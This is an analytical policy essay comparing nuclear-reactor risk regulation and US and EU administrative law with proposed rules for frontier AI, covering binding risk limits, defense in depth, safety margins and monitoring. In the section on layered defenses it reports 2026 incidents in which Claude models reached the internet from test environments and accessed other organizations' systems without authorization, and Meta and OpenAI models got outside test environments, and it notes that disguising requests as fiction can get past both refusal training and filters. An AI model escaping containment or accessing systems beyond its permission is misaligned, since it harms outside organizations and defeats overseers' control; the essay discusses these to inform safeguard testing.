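The Supreme Court came close to saying how much risk is too much in its 1980 benzene decision. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit on benzene, which causes leukemia, from 10 parts per million of workplace air to 1. It assumed that no exposure was safe and did not estimate how many deaths the stricter limit would prevent. The court set the limit aside. In the lead opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that OSHA first had to find that existing exposures posed a significant risk.

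Stevens gave the example that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but a reasonable person might well consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from regularly breathing gasoline vapor significant. The agency can use its judgment in the millionfold range between these figures. Stevens did not require scientific certainty, and he allowed cautious assumptions. OSHA has since used his 1 in 1,000 figure, applied over a working life, as a benchmark. Under a statute like OSHA's, a rough risk estimate can help a regulator defend a restriction in court, even if the estimate is too uncertain to serve as a limit.

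Courts have also decided when a regulator may consider cost. The 1985 version of the NRC's Backfit Rule did not excuse any plant from adequate protection because of cost, but the agency's lawyers said the NRC would weigh costs if it tightened that standard. Judge Mikva (1987), in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, held that the Atomic Energy Act forbids the NRC to consider cost when setting or enforcing the standard, but allows it to do so for measures that go beyond the standard. The court struck down the whole rule because it was too vague to keep the commissioners within the law, and Mikva suspected that they had made it vague on purpose.

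An official applying this standard also can't consider how much a company has already spent or how useful its plant would be. Mikva quoted a 1973 decision in which the NRC's predecessor wrote that a plant is "no safer because it is needed." If an AI law adopted the same standard, a developer could not defend a dangerous model by pointing to its training costs or its value to medicine.

After the NRC revised the rule, the Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, seeking "objective criteria" to separate measures needed for adequate protection from optional improvements. Mikva (1989), in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n*, upheld the new rule even though it lacked such criteria. According to the American Nuclear Society, neither the agency nor the courts have considered numeric criteria for adequate protection practical. This gives officials a good deal of power,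 because when they decide whether a measure is needed for adequate protection, they also decide whether its cost matters.

The third case, *Limerick Ecology Action v. NRC*, concerned how far a policy statement can settle an issue. A citizens' group wanted the NRC to consider design changes that would reduce the harm from a severe accident at the Limerick plant near Philadelphia. The agency's licensing boards refused, citing a 1985 policy statement which said that existing plants posed no undue risk and that individual hearings should not address such changes. The Third Circuit (1989) ruled that an agency applying a policy statement must defend the policy as if it had never issued the statement. The court rejected the NRC's argument that the group had been free to challenge the policy, because the agency's own boards had treated the matter as closed.

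A formal rule can sometimes settle such an issue for every plant. In 1983 the Supreme Court let the NRC assume by rule that permanently stored nuclear waste would have no significant effect on the environment. The agency expected waste from all plants to go to a common site, but the risk from an accident depends on the plant. About seven million people were likely to live within 50 miles of Limerick by 2000, so an accident there could do far more harm than the same accident at a remote plant.

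The judges deferred more to the NRC on how it measured risk. As in its 1983 safety goals, the agency had left out sabotage because it considered the risk impossible to measure. An expert supporting the citizens' group counted at least 11 acts of sabotage by insiders between 1971 and 1981, but the NRC's boards found this insufficient and the court accepted their view. The NRC also stopped counting an accident's economic damage after one year, which the judges called "a surprisingly short time" but allowed.

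The group lost on sabotage largely because it offered no workable method for estimating the risk. Someone challenging an AI regulator today could point to published methods, such as the cyberattack models by Murray and colleagues. The regulator could still argue that the results are unreliable, but would find it harder to claim that nobody can estimate the risk.

*Limerick* was partly about environmental review, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies on how much such reviews must cover. A court today might therefore accept a less thorough study of the design changes. The ruling on policy statements is more secure because it follows from general administrative law.

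### What Loper Bright changes

For forty years, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. The legal scholar Bolinder (2026) argues that courts must identify an agency's authority and its limits before asking, under *State Farm*, whether the agency used that authority reasonably.

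Suppose Congress let an agency block AI models that pose an "unreasonable risk," and the agency set a binding limit of 1 in 10,000 per year. Before 2024, the agency could have defended the limit partly as a reasonable reading of that phrase. Now a court would decide for itself whether Congress had given the agency power to set such a limit. If the court decided it hadn't, it would strike down the limit, however well the agency had explained it. Otherwise, the agency would still have considerable freedom to choose the number, as long as it explained its choice. This change affects binding limits more than guidance, because guidance isn't meant to be legally binding.

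The change has less effect on the reactor cases. Mikva thought the Atomic Energy Act was so clear on costs that deference would have made no difference. In *Limerick*, the court deferred to the agency's technical judgment about sabotage, not to its reading of a law.

### One estimate in three legal forms

Now suppose a developer wants to release a model under this law, and the 1 in 10,000 applies to the added risk of a biological attack, as in the earlier example with 20 attempts a year. Each attempt that gets past the safeguards has an extra 50 in a million chance of success. The agency believes the safeguards stop 85 percent of attempts, so three get through, and the added risk is

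3 × 0.00005 = 0.00015, or 1.5 in 10,000 per year.

The developer believes the safeguards stop 93 percent, which would put the risk at 0.7 in 10,000. All these figures are invented. The table shows what happens if the law makes 1 in 10,000 a binding limit, a presumption that officials can depart from only with written reasons, or one factor to consider.

| | Binding limit | Presumption | Factor to consider |
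|---|---|---|---|
| **What the developer can predict** | Refusal if the agency's estimate stays at 1.5 | Refusal unless the developer proves a published ground for an exception | Little, except from earlier decisions |
| **What an opponent can challenge** | The estimate, or any approval above the limit | The estimate, or the reasons for an exception | A failure to consider the estimate or explain the decision |
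| **What a court would examine** | Whether the law allows the limit and the agency followed its method | Whether the reasons fit the published grounds, the evidence and earlier cases | Whether the agency considered the estimate and gave a rational explanation |

Under a binding limit, the decision depends on whether the safeguards stop 85 or 93 percent of attempts. The developer can't predict that decision unless it knows how the agency will test the safeguards. Judges would probably defer to the agency's test if it was reasonable. But if the agency approved the model while its own estimate was still 1.5, above the limit, an opponent who sued would almost certainly win.

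Suppose that, under the presumption, the agency has published two grounds for an exception: outside testers have confirmed the safeguards, or only vetted laboratories will have access. The developer could restrict access to vetted laboratories and reasonably expect approval. If the agency instead approved a public release because the model was important to the economy, an opponent could object that economic importance was not a published ground.

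The *Limerick* judges cited an earlier decision that a presumption is not a binding norm if people can challenge it in each case. An agency might therefore be able to issue one as guidance. Adopting it through public rulemaking would be safer, and the rule could also require officials to give written reasons. The grounds for an exception would have to be specific, because exempting any model with "adequate safeguards" would give officials almost as much freedom as having no presumption.

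If the number is only one factor in the decision, the agency could approve the model because 1.5 is close to 1 and the estimate is uncertain, or refuse it because that same uncertainty means the true risk might be much higher. A court would probably uphold either decision if the agency explained it carefully. This makes it hard for the developer to predict the agency's decision when deciding whether to spend money on training.

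Winning in court doesn't always change the result, because judges often return a decision to the agency, as in *State Farm*, and the agency may reach the same result with better reasons. The case can also take a year or more. A developer that wins will have lost sales in the meantime, and an opponent of a model's release may win too late to prevent the harm. For example, if the developer has already published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), nobody can recall the copies.

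An opponent therefore needs a court to stop the release at the start. It is easier to show quickly that an approval exceeds a limit, or lacks the required written reasons, than to show that officials weighed the evidence irrationally.

### Arguments about discretion

Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, argues that courts should keep demanding reasons and evidence because US policy now swings from one president to the next. The government used to change its legal position before the Supreme Court about once every two years, but a recent study found as many as 20 changes in three years. If each administration can reverse the last one's rules without good evidence, companies can't plan, which is a serious problem for a risk guideline meant to apply to reactors for 60 years.

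Justice William Rehnquist took the opposing view in a partial dissent in *State Farm*, writing that a change of administration is a "perfectly reasonable basis" for reappraising costs and benefits within the limits Congress has set. How much risk to accept is partly a political question, so voters should be able to influence the answer. They can still do so if officials have to explain a change in policy and deal honestly with the evidence.

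Discretion may also be more practical for frontier AI. In *Rules versus Standards* (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that precise rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they are most worthwhile when similar cases come up often. The NRC decides many similar licensing requests every year. Frontier AI models are released much less often and change quickly, so a detailed rule might be out of date before officials had used it many times. This argument for discretion is weaker for a simple ceiling on risk, which doesn't depend on how a model works, than for the method of calculating the risk.

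Some regulators doubt that a single number can capture safety. In votes recorded in the NRC's *Options for Risk-Informed Revisions to 10 CFR Part 50* (1999), Commissioner Nils Diaz argued that the boundary of safe operation is too complex to define "by a line or a threshold." Chairman Shirley Jackson wanted staff to have more freedom to ask about risk, but also guidance to keep them disciplined and consistent. Requiring written reasons could serve both aims, because officials could depart from the number but would have to explain why they treated similar cases differently.

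Courts may not always be able to demand such explanations. Pierce notes that the Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise general statement" of a rule's basis and purpose. In 1935 the Supreme Court upheld a rule simply because the agency's lawyer could suggest a plausible reason for it. The current court, which emphasizes the text of statutes, could return to a weaker test, although in 2025 it unanimously relied on an agency's duty to explain a change in position. It is also unclear whether the president must give reasons in the same way.

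A weaker test would do the most damage where the risk number is only one factor in the decision, because a court can enforce little there besides the duty to explain. Under a binding limit, judges could still compare the estimate with the limit. A presumption would also keep much of its force if a statute or formal rule required written reasons.

### Review in EU courts

A company can challenge a European Commission decision under the EU's AI Act in the General Court and appeal on points of law to the Court of Justice. On complex technical questions, these courts look for a "manifest error." They also check whether the Commission gave adequate reasons and whether its evidence is accurate, reliable and complete enough to support its conclusion. A disputed risk estimate would therefore get roughly the same kind of scrutiny as in the United States. Judges have more power over fines, which they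 can cancel, reduce or increase.

In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed even though scientists disagreed about the danger. It held that authorities may act before they have proved a risk, but not against a purely hypothetical one. They may also depart from an expert committee's opinion if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality.

EU law treats published guidelines more strictly than US law treats policy statements. An institution can depart from its own guidelines in a particular case only if it gives reasons compatible with equal treatment. If the Commission published 1 in 10,000 as guidance, the number would therefore work much like the presumption in the table.

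Opponents of a model would have a harder time, because people who challenge a decision addressed to someone else must usually show that it affects them directly and individually. A group like Limerick Ecology Action would rarely meet that test if it contested a Commission decision that let a developer keep its model on the market.

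## Whether frontier AI has safety requirements for the numbers to complement

When NRC reviewers reject a plant with a low risk estimate, they can point to a rule it breaks or a layer of protection it lacks. An official reviewing an AI model would need similar grounds. Without them, risk-informed regulation of AI would give officials little to base a decision on except a number they may disregard.

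The NRC's five principles for license changes offer a way to check which safety requirements AI regulation has so far. Suppose a developer wants to replace its public model with a stronger one with much more knowledge of biology. The developer has trained the new model to refuse dangerous requests, added a filter that scans questions and answers, and assigned staff to watch for suspicious accounts.

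### The rules a release must meet

Under the first principle, a change must meet current regulations. Three US states have passed frontier AI laws, but as of December 2026 only California's SB 53 is in force. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law take effect on January 1, 2027, and the main duties in Illinois start a year later. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and place the heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

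These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new model before releasing it. Under the statute, as reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12*, a developer must also "comply with" its own framework, so a company that ignores its published promises breaks the law. But the company decides what to promise, as if the NRC let the company with one generator write a rule that required one generator. A California State Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

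The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the Code of Practice also send regulators a report justifying each release. Neither the Act nor the Code specifies what a model must withstand, whereas Criterion 17 does so for a reactor's power supply.

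The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

| | Main duty | Outside check | If the developer falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Under the Code, outside evaluators, with exceptions | Fines; the Commission can have the model restricted or withdrawn |
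| **California** | Publish and follow a framework; report on each model | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| **New York, from 2027** | Much the same as California | None | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| **Illinois, mostly from 2028** | Much the same as California | Annual audit | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| **White House accord** | Monitor capabilities and alignment | External auditor | No legal penalty |

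The fines are small for companies of this size. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists California's maximum penalty as $1 million, which is at most 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue.

None of these laws requires approval before a release. An NRC reviewer uses a risk estimate to help decide whether a company may go ahead, but in the United States the AI developer makes that decision itself. A risk guideline would therefore need both other requirements alongside it and an official with the power to refuse a release.

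### Whether the layers fail separately

The second principle calls for defense in depth. The invented developer has three layers of defense, which is more than any of the state laws specifically requires. The NRC's Part 53, by contrast, forbids relying only on a single feature, human action or program.

The White House accord lists four layers: internal controls on the model, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. Only the controls act on the model, and the other three check whether the controls work. A reactor's containment can hold in radioactive material after the cooling has failed, but an auditor can't stop misuse that happens before the audit. Auditors are better suited to finding faults that persist, like the corrosion that went unnoticed at Davis-Besse for at least four years.

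Layers also help less if they fail together. Suppose 20 groups a year try to get help with a biological weapon, the refusal training fails against one in ten, and the filter misses one in ten. If the failures are independent, one group gets through every five years. But disguising a request as fiction might get past both the refusal training and the filter. If the filter misses half the requests that get past the refusal training, one group gets through every year.

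Some events, such as theft of the model's weights, would defeat several layers at once. The thieves could run the model without the filter or the account checks and retrain it to stop refusing, so security against theft is part of the defense against misuse. Under Illinois law, a developer's framework must describe how it secures its unreleased weights, but the developer chooses the level of security (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

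Developers' incident reports from 2026 also give reason to doubt that safeguards fail independently. According to Mascellino, Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models got outside the test environment. In Anthropic's cases, two protections failed in the same episode, because the environment did not contain the model and the model did not stay out of other organizations' systems.

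If each protection failed independently once in 1,000 tests, both would fail together once in a million, and Anthropic would have to run about four million tests to expect four such cases. These rates are invented, and the reports are a biased sample, because a model that reached the internet and did nothing harmful would attract less attention. But the two failures could plausibly share a cause. In a test of hacking skill, the developer asks the model to attack, so the model's restraint may be missing when the isolation fails. We can't tell from the reports how often safeguards fail together, but the reports are a good reason to make developers test for it.

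### Margins and small increases

The third principle requires sufficient safety margins. For a model, the margin could be the distance between its test results and a capability threshold. Suppose the invented developer decides that the release would be too dangerous if the model let novices complete a difficult laboratory step 60 percent of the time. In its trial they succeed 40 percent of the time, so the margin is 20 percentage points. If users later raise the success rate by 15 points with better prompts or new tools, the margin falls to five.

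The EU Code requires signatories to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for later gains in capability, weaknesses in the tests and the possibility that people will get around the safeguards. But each company decides how large the margin should be. The developer's 60 percent is itself a judgment about where danger begins, unlike the pressure at which a containment would burst, which engineers can calculate.

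The fourth principle, that any increase in risk be small, has even less to build on. The state laws contain many numbers, but they determine which companies are covered, how quickly they must report and how much harm counts as catastrophic. Illinois defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Levi and colleagues put New York's figure at 100 people, while Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three states' definitions virtually identical. Either way, a risk threshold needs both a severity and a probability, and the laws specify only the severity.

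An official could borrow the proportion used by the NRC, which normally won't consider an increase in core damage frequency larger than a tenth of its ceiling on the total. With the invented limit of 1 in 10,000 per year for biological attacks, each release could then add 1 in 100,000 per year. If two aided attempts a year get past the safeguards, the model could be allowed to raise the success rate of each by only 5 in a million, which in the earlier example was too little for a small trial to detect reliably. The official could use the principle only if the developer showed, from cautious assumptions, that the increase was far below the limit.

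### What happens after the release

Current law comes closest to the NRC's approach on the fifth principle, monitoring. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and California gives them 15 days. Illinois shortens the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) also requires large developers to send the state periodic summaries of the risks from using their models internally, which matters because a model can cause harm before it is released.

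But the NRC wants monitoring to show whether equipment performs as well as the analysis assumed. If the hypothetical developer's safeguards stop fewer dangerous requests than the developer assumed, there may be no reportable incident until an attack succeeds. A useful monitoring rule would require the developer to keep testing the safeguards and report how often people get past them.

The Illinois audits could eventually provide some of this information. The law requires auditors with expertise in frontier models, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* notes that they must be free of financial conflicts. But they will audit compliance with the law, which mostly requires developers to follow their own frameworks. A company with weak safeguards could pass by describing them accurately and using them as described.

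Auditors will come sooner under the White House commitments, in which companies agreed to hire them by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. But the commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Wang (2025) studied an earlier set of commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* and recommended that policymakers address those that were underspecified.

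### Fixed steps without a risk number

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed legislation that would fill some of these gaps without setting a numerical limit on risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build and test their models. This argument supports regulating what developers do, but it doesn't count against estimating risk. A reactor's risk also depends on its design and operation, and a PRA is meant to show how.

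*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes the plan's five parts. Developers would have to assess risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test each model. Evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

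The waiting period resembles a deterministic requirement because it would apply however low the developer's risk estimate was. It is also a kind of safety margin that gives evaluators time to find problems before a flawed model influences its successor. Anthropic says it already waits 14 days. It has also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. Those steps show that a delay is practical, but Anthropic can shorten a voluntary delay at any time.

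The most important change may be that the government could block a release, or stop internal training and use, if a model posed "an unacceptable risk to the public." This would create a decision that a risk estimate could inform. Amodei also wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary and secretive judgments, but a clear process can't fully prevent them while "unacceptable" is undefined. A published risk figure, used as a presumption, would partly define the word.

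The plan would provide more scrutiny than protection. Tests, assessments and embedded evaluators can reveal that a model has only one working safeguard, but the outline doesn't require a second, so officials would have to establish that having only one is a reason for refusal.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's earlier essay, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. This is a good argument against letting Anthropic set the rules, but a weaker one against mandatory testing by people who don't work for the company. Amodei himself argues that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one careless company could put the public at risk.

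### The case for making the number bind

One conclusion is that AI needs a binding risk limit more than reactors do. NRC officials had decades of rules behind them and still let Davis-Besse keep running. An official regulating AI, with few rules to cite, would find it even harder to refuse a determined company. If the risk estimate is the official's only firm basis for refusing, treating it as guidance removes that basis.

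The opposing view, that a binding number would work no better than guidance because it depends on the same missing layers, is only partly right. Two hypothetical cases show this, both with a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year and a true risk of 5 in 10,000.

If analysts correctly estimate that a model's risk is above the limit, a binding limit stops the release even if the law requires no safeguards. Under a guideline, an official might give in and approve the release.

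In the other case, the analysts miss a way around the safeguards and estimate the risk at 0.5 in 10,000. The model passes whether or not the limit is binding, because a binding limit protects against officials who give in to pressure, not against mistaken estimates. An additional, independent safeguard that stopped nine in ten attempts, including those the analysts missed, would reduce the true risk from 5 in 10,000 to 0.5 in 10,000.

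For AI, the second danger is at least as serious as the first, because the estimates are so unreliable. A regulator could require developers to prove that their risk is below the limit even under pessimistic assumptions. That would catch more underestimates, but it would still miss dangers nobody had thought to include.

A binding limit also needs detailed rules, such as the compulsory Dutch method. An AI limit would need standard tests of capabilities and safeguards, and rules about who conducts them. A regulator that chose a binding number would therefore still have to write requirements.

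### The case for building requirements first

The other conclusion is that regulators should write those requirements before they argue about whether risk numbers should be binding. Nuclear regulators worked in that order and had deterministic rules in place long before the first PRA.

One objection to completing the requirements before using any risk numbers is that AI changes quickly. Reactor designs last for decades, while a rule about today's AI filters could be obsolete in a year. A regulator without risk estimates may also write the wrong rules. Risk assessments revealed needless work on reactor valves and the danger of station blackouts, and a regulator that waited for a complete set of requirements would go without that kind of help.

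But some requirements don't depend on a reliable estimate of the total risk. A regulator could adopt a single-failure rule, which would require a model's safeguards to block most dangerous requests even when testers switch any one of them off. Testers could also collect the requests that get past the model's refusal training and count how many its filter stops. If the filter normally catches 90 percent of dangerous requests but only half of the ones in this group, the two layers share a weakness.

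Such a rule would use numbers, but they would describe something testers can observe in days. It would also apply to any model with safeguards, whatever technique the developer used. It would be hard to apply to models with published weights because users can remove the safeguards. A regulator would have to judge those models mainly by their capabilities.

These tests would also improve the risk estimates. In the invented example with 20 attempts, the number of successful requests differs by a factor of five depending on whether the filter and the refusal training fail together. In the meantime, an official could use the rough estimate as guidance, as long as the law also gave someone the power to refuse a model that failed the fixed tests.

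The companies' minimum standards, due on January 31, could become a starting point for safety requirements, since measures under the White House accord might eventually become law. If the standards only require each company to have a filter, an auditor can confirm only that it exists. Requiring the filter to stop nine in ten of the requests that get past the refusal training would let an auditor check whether it provides an effective second layer of protection.
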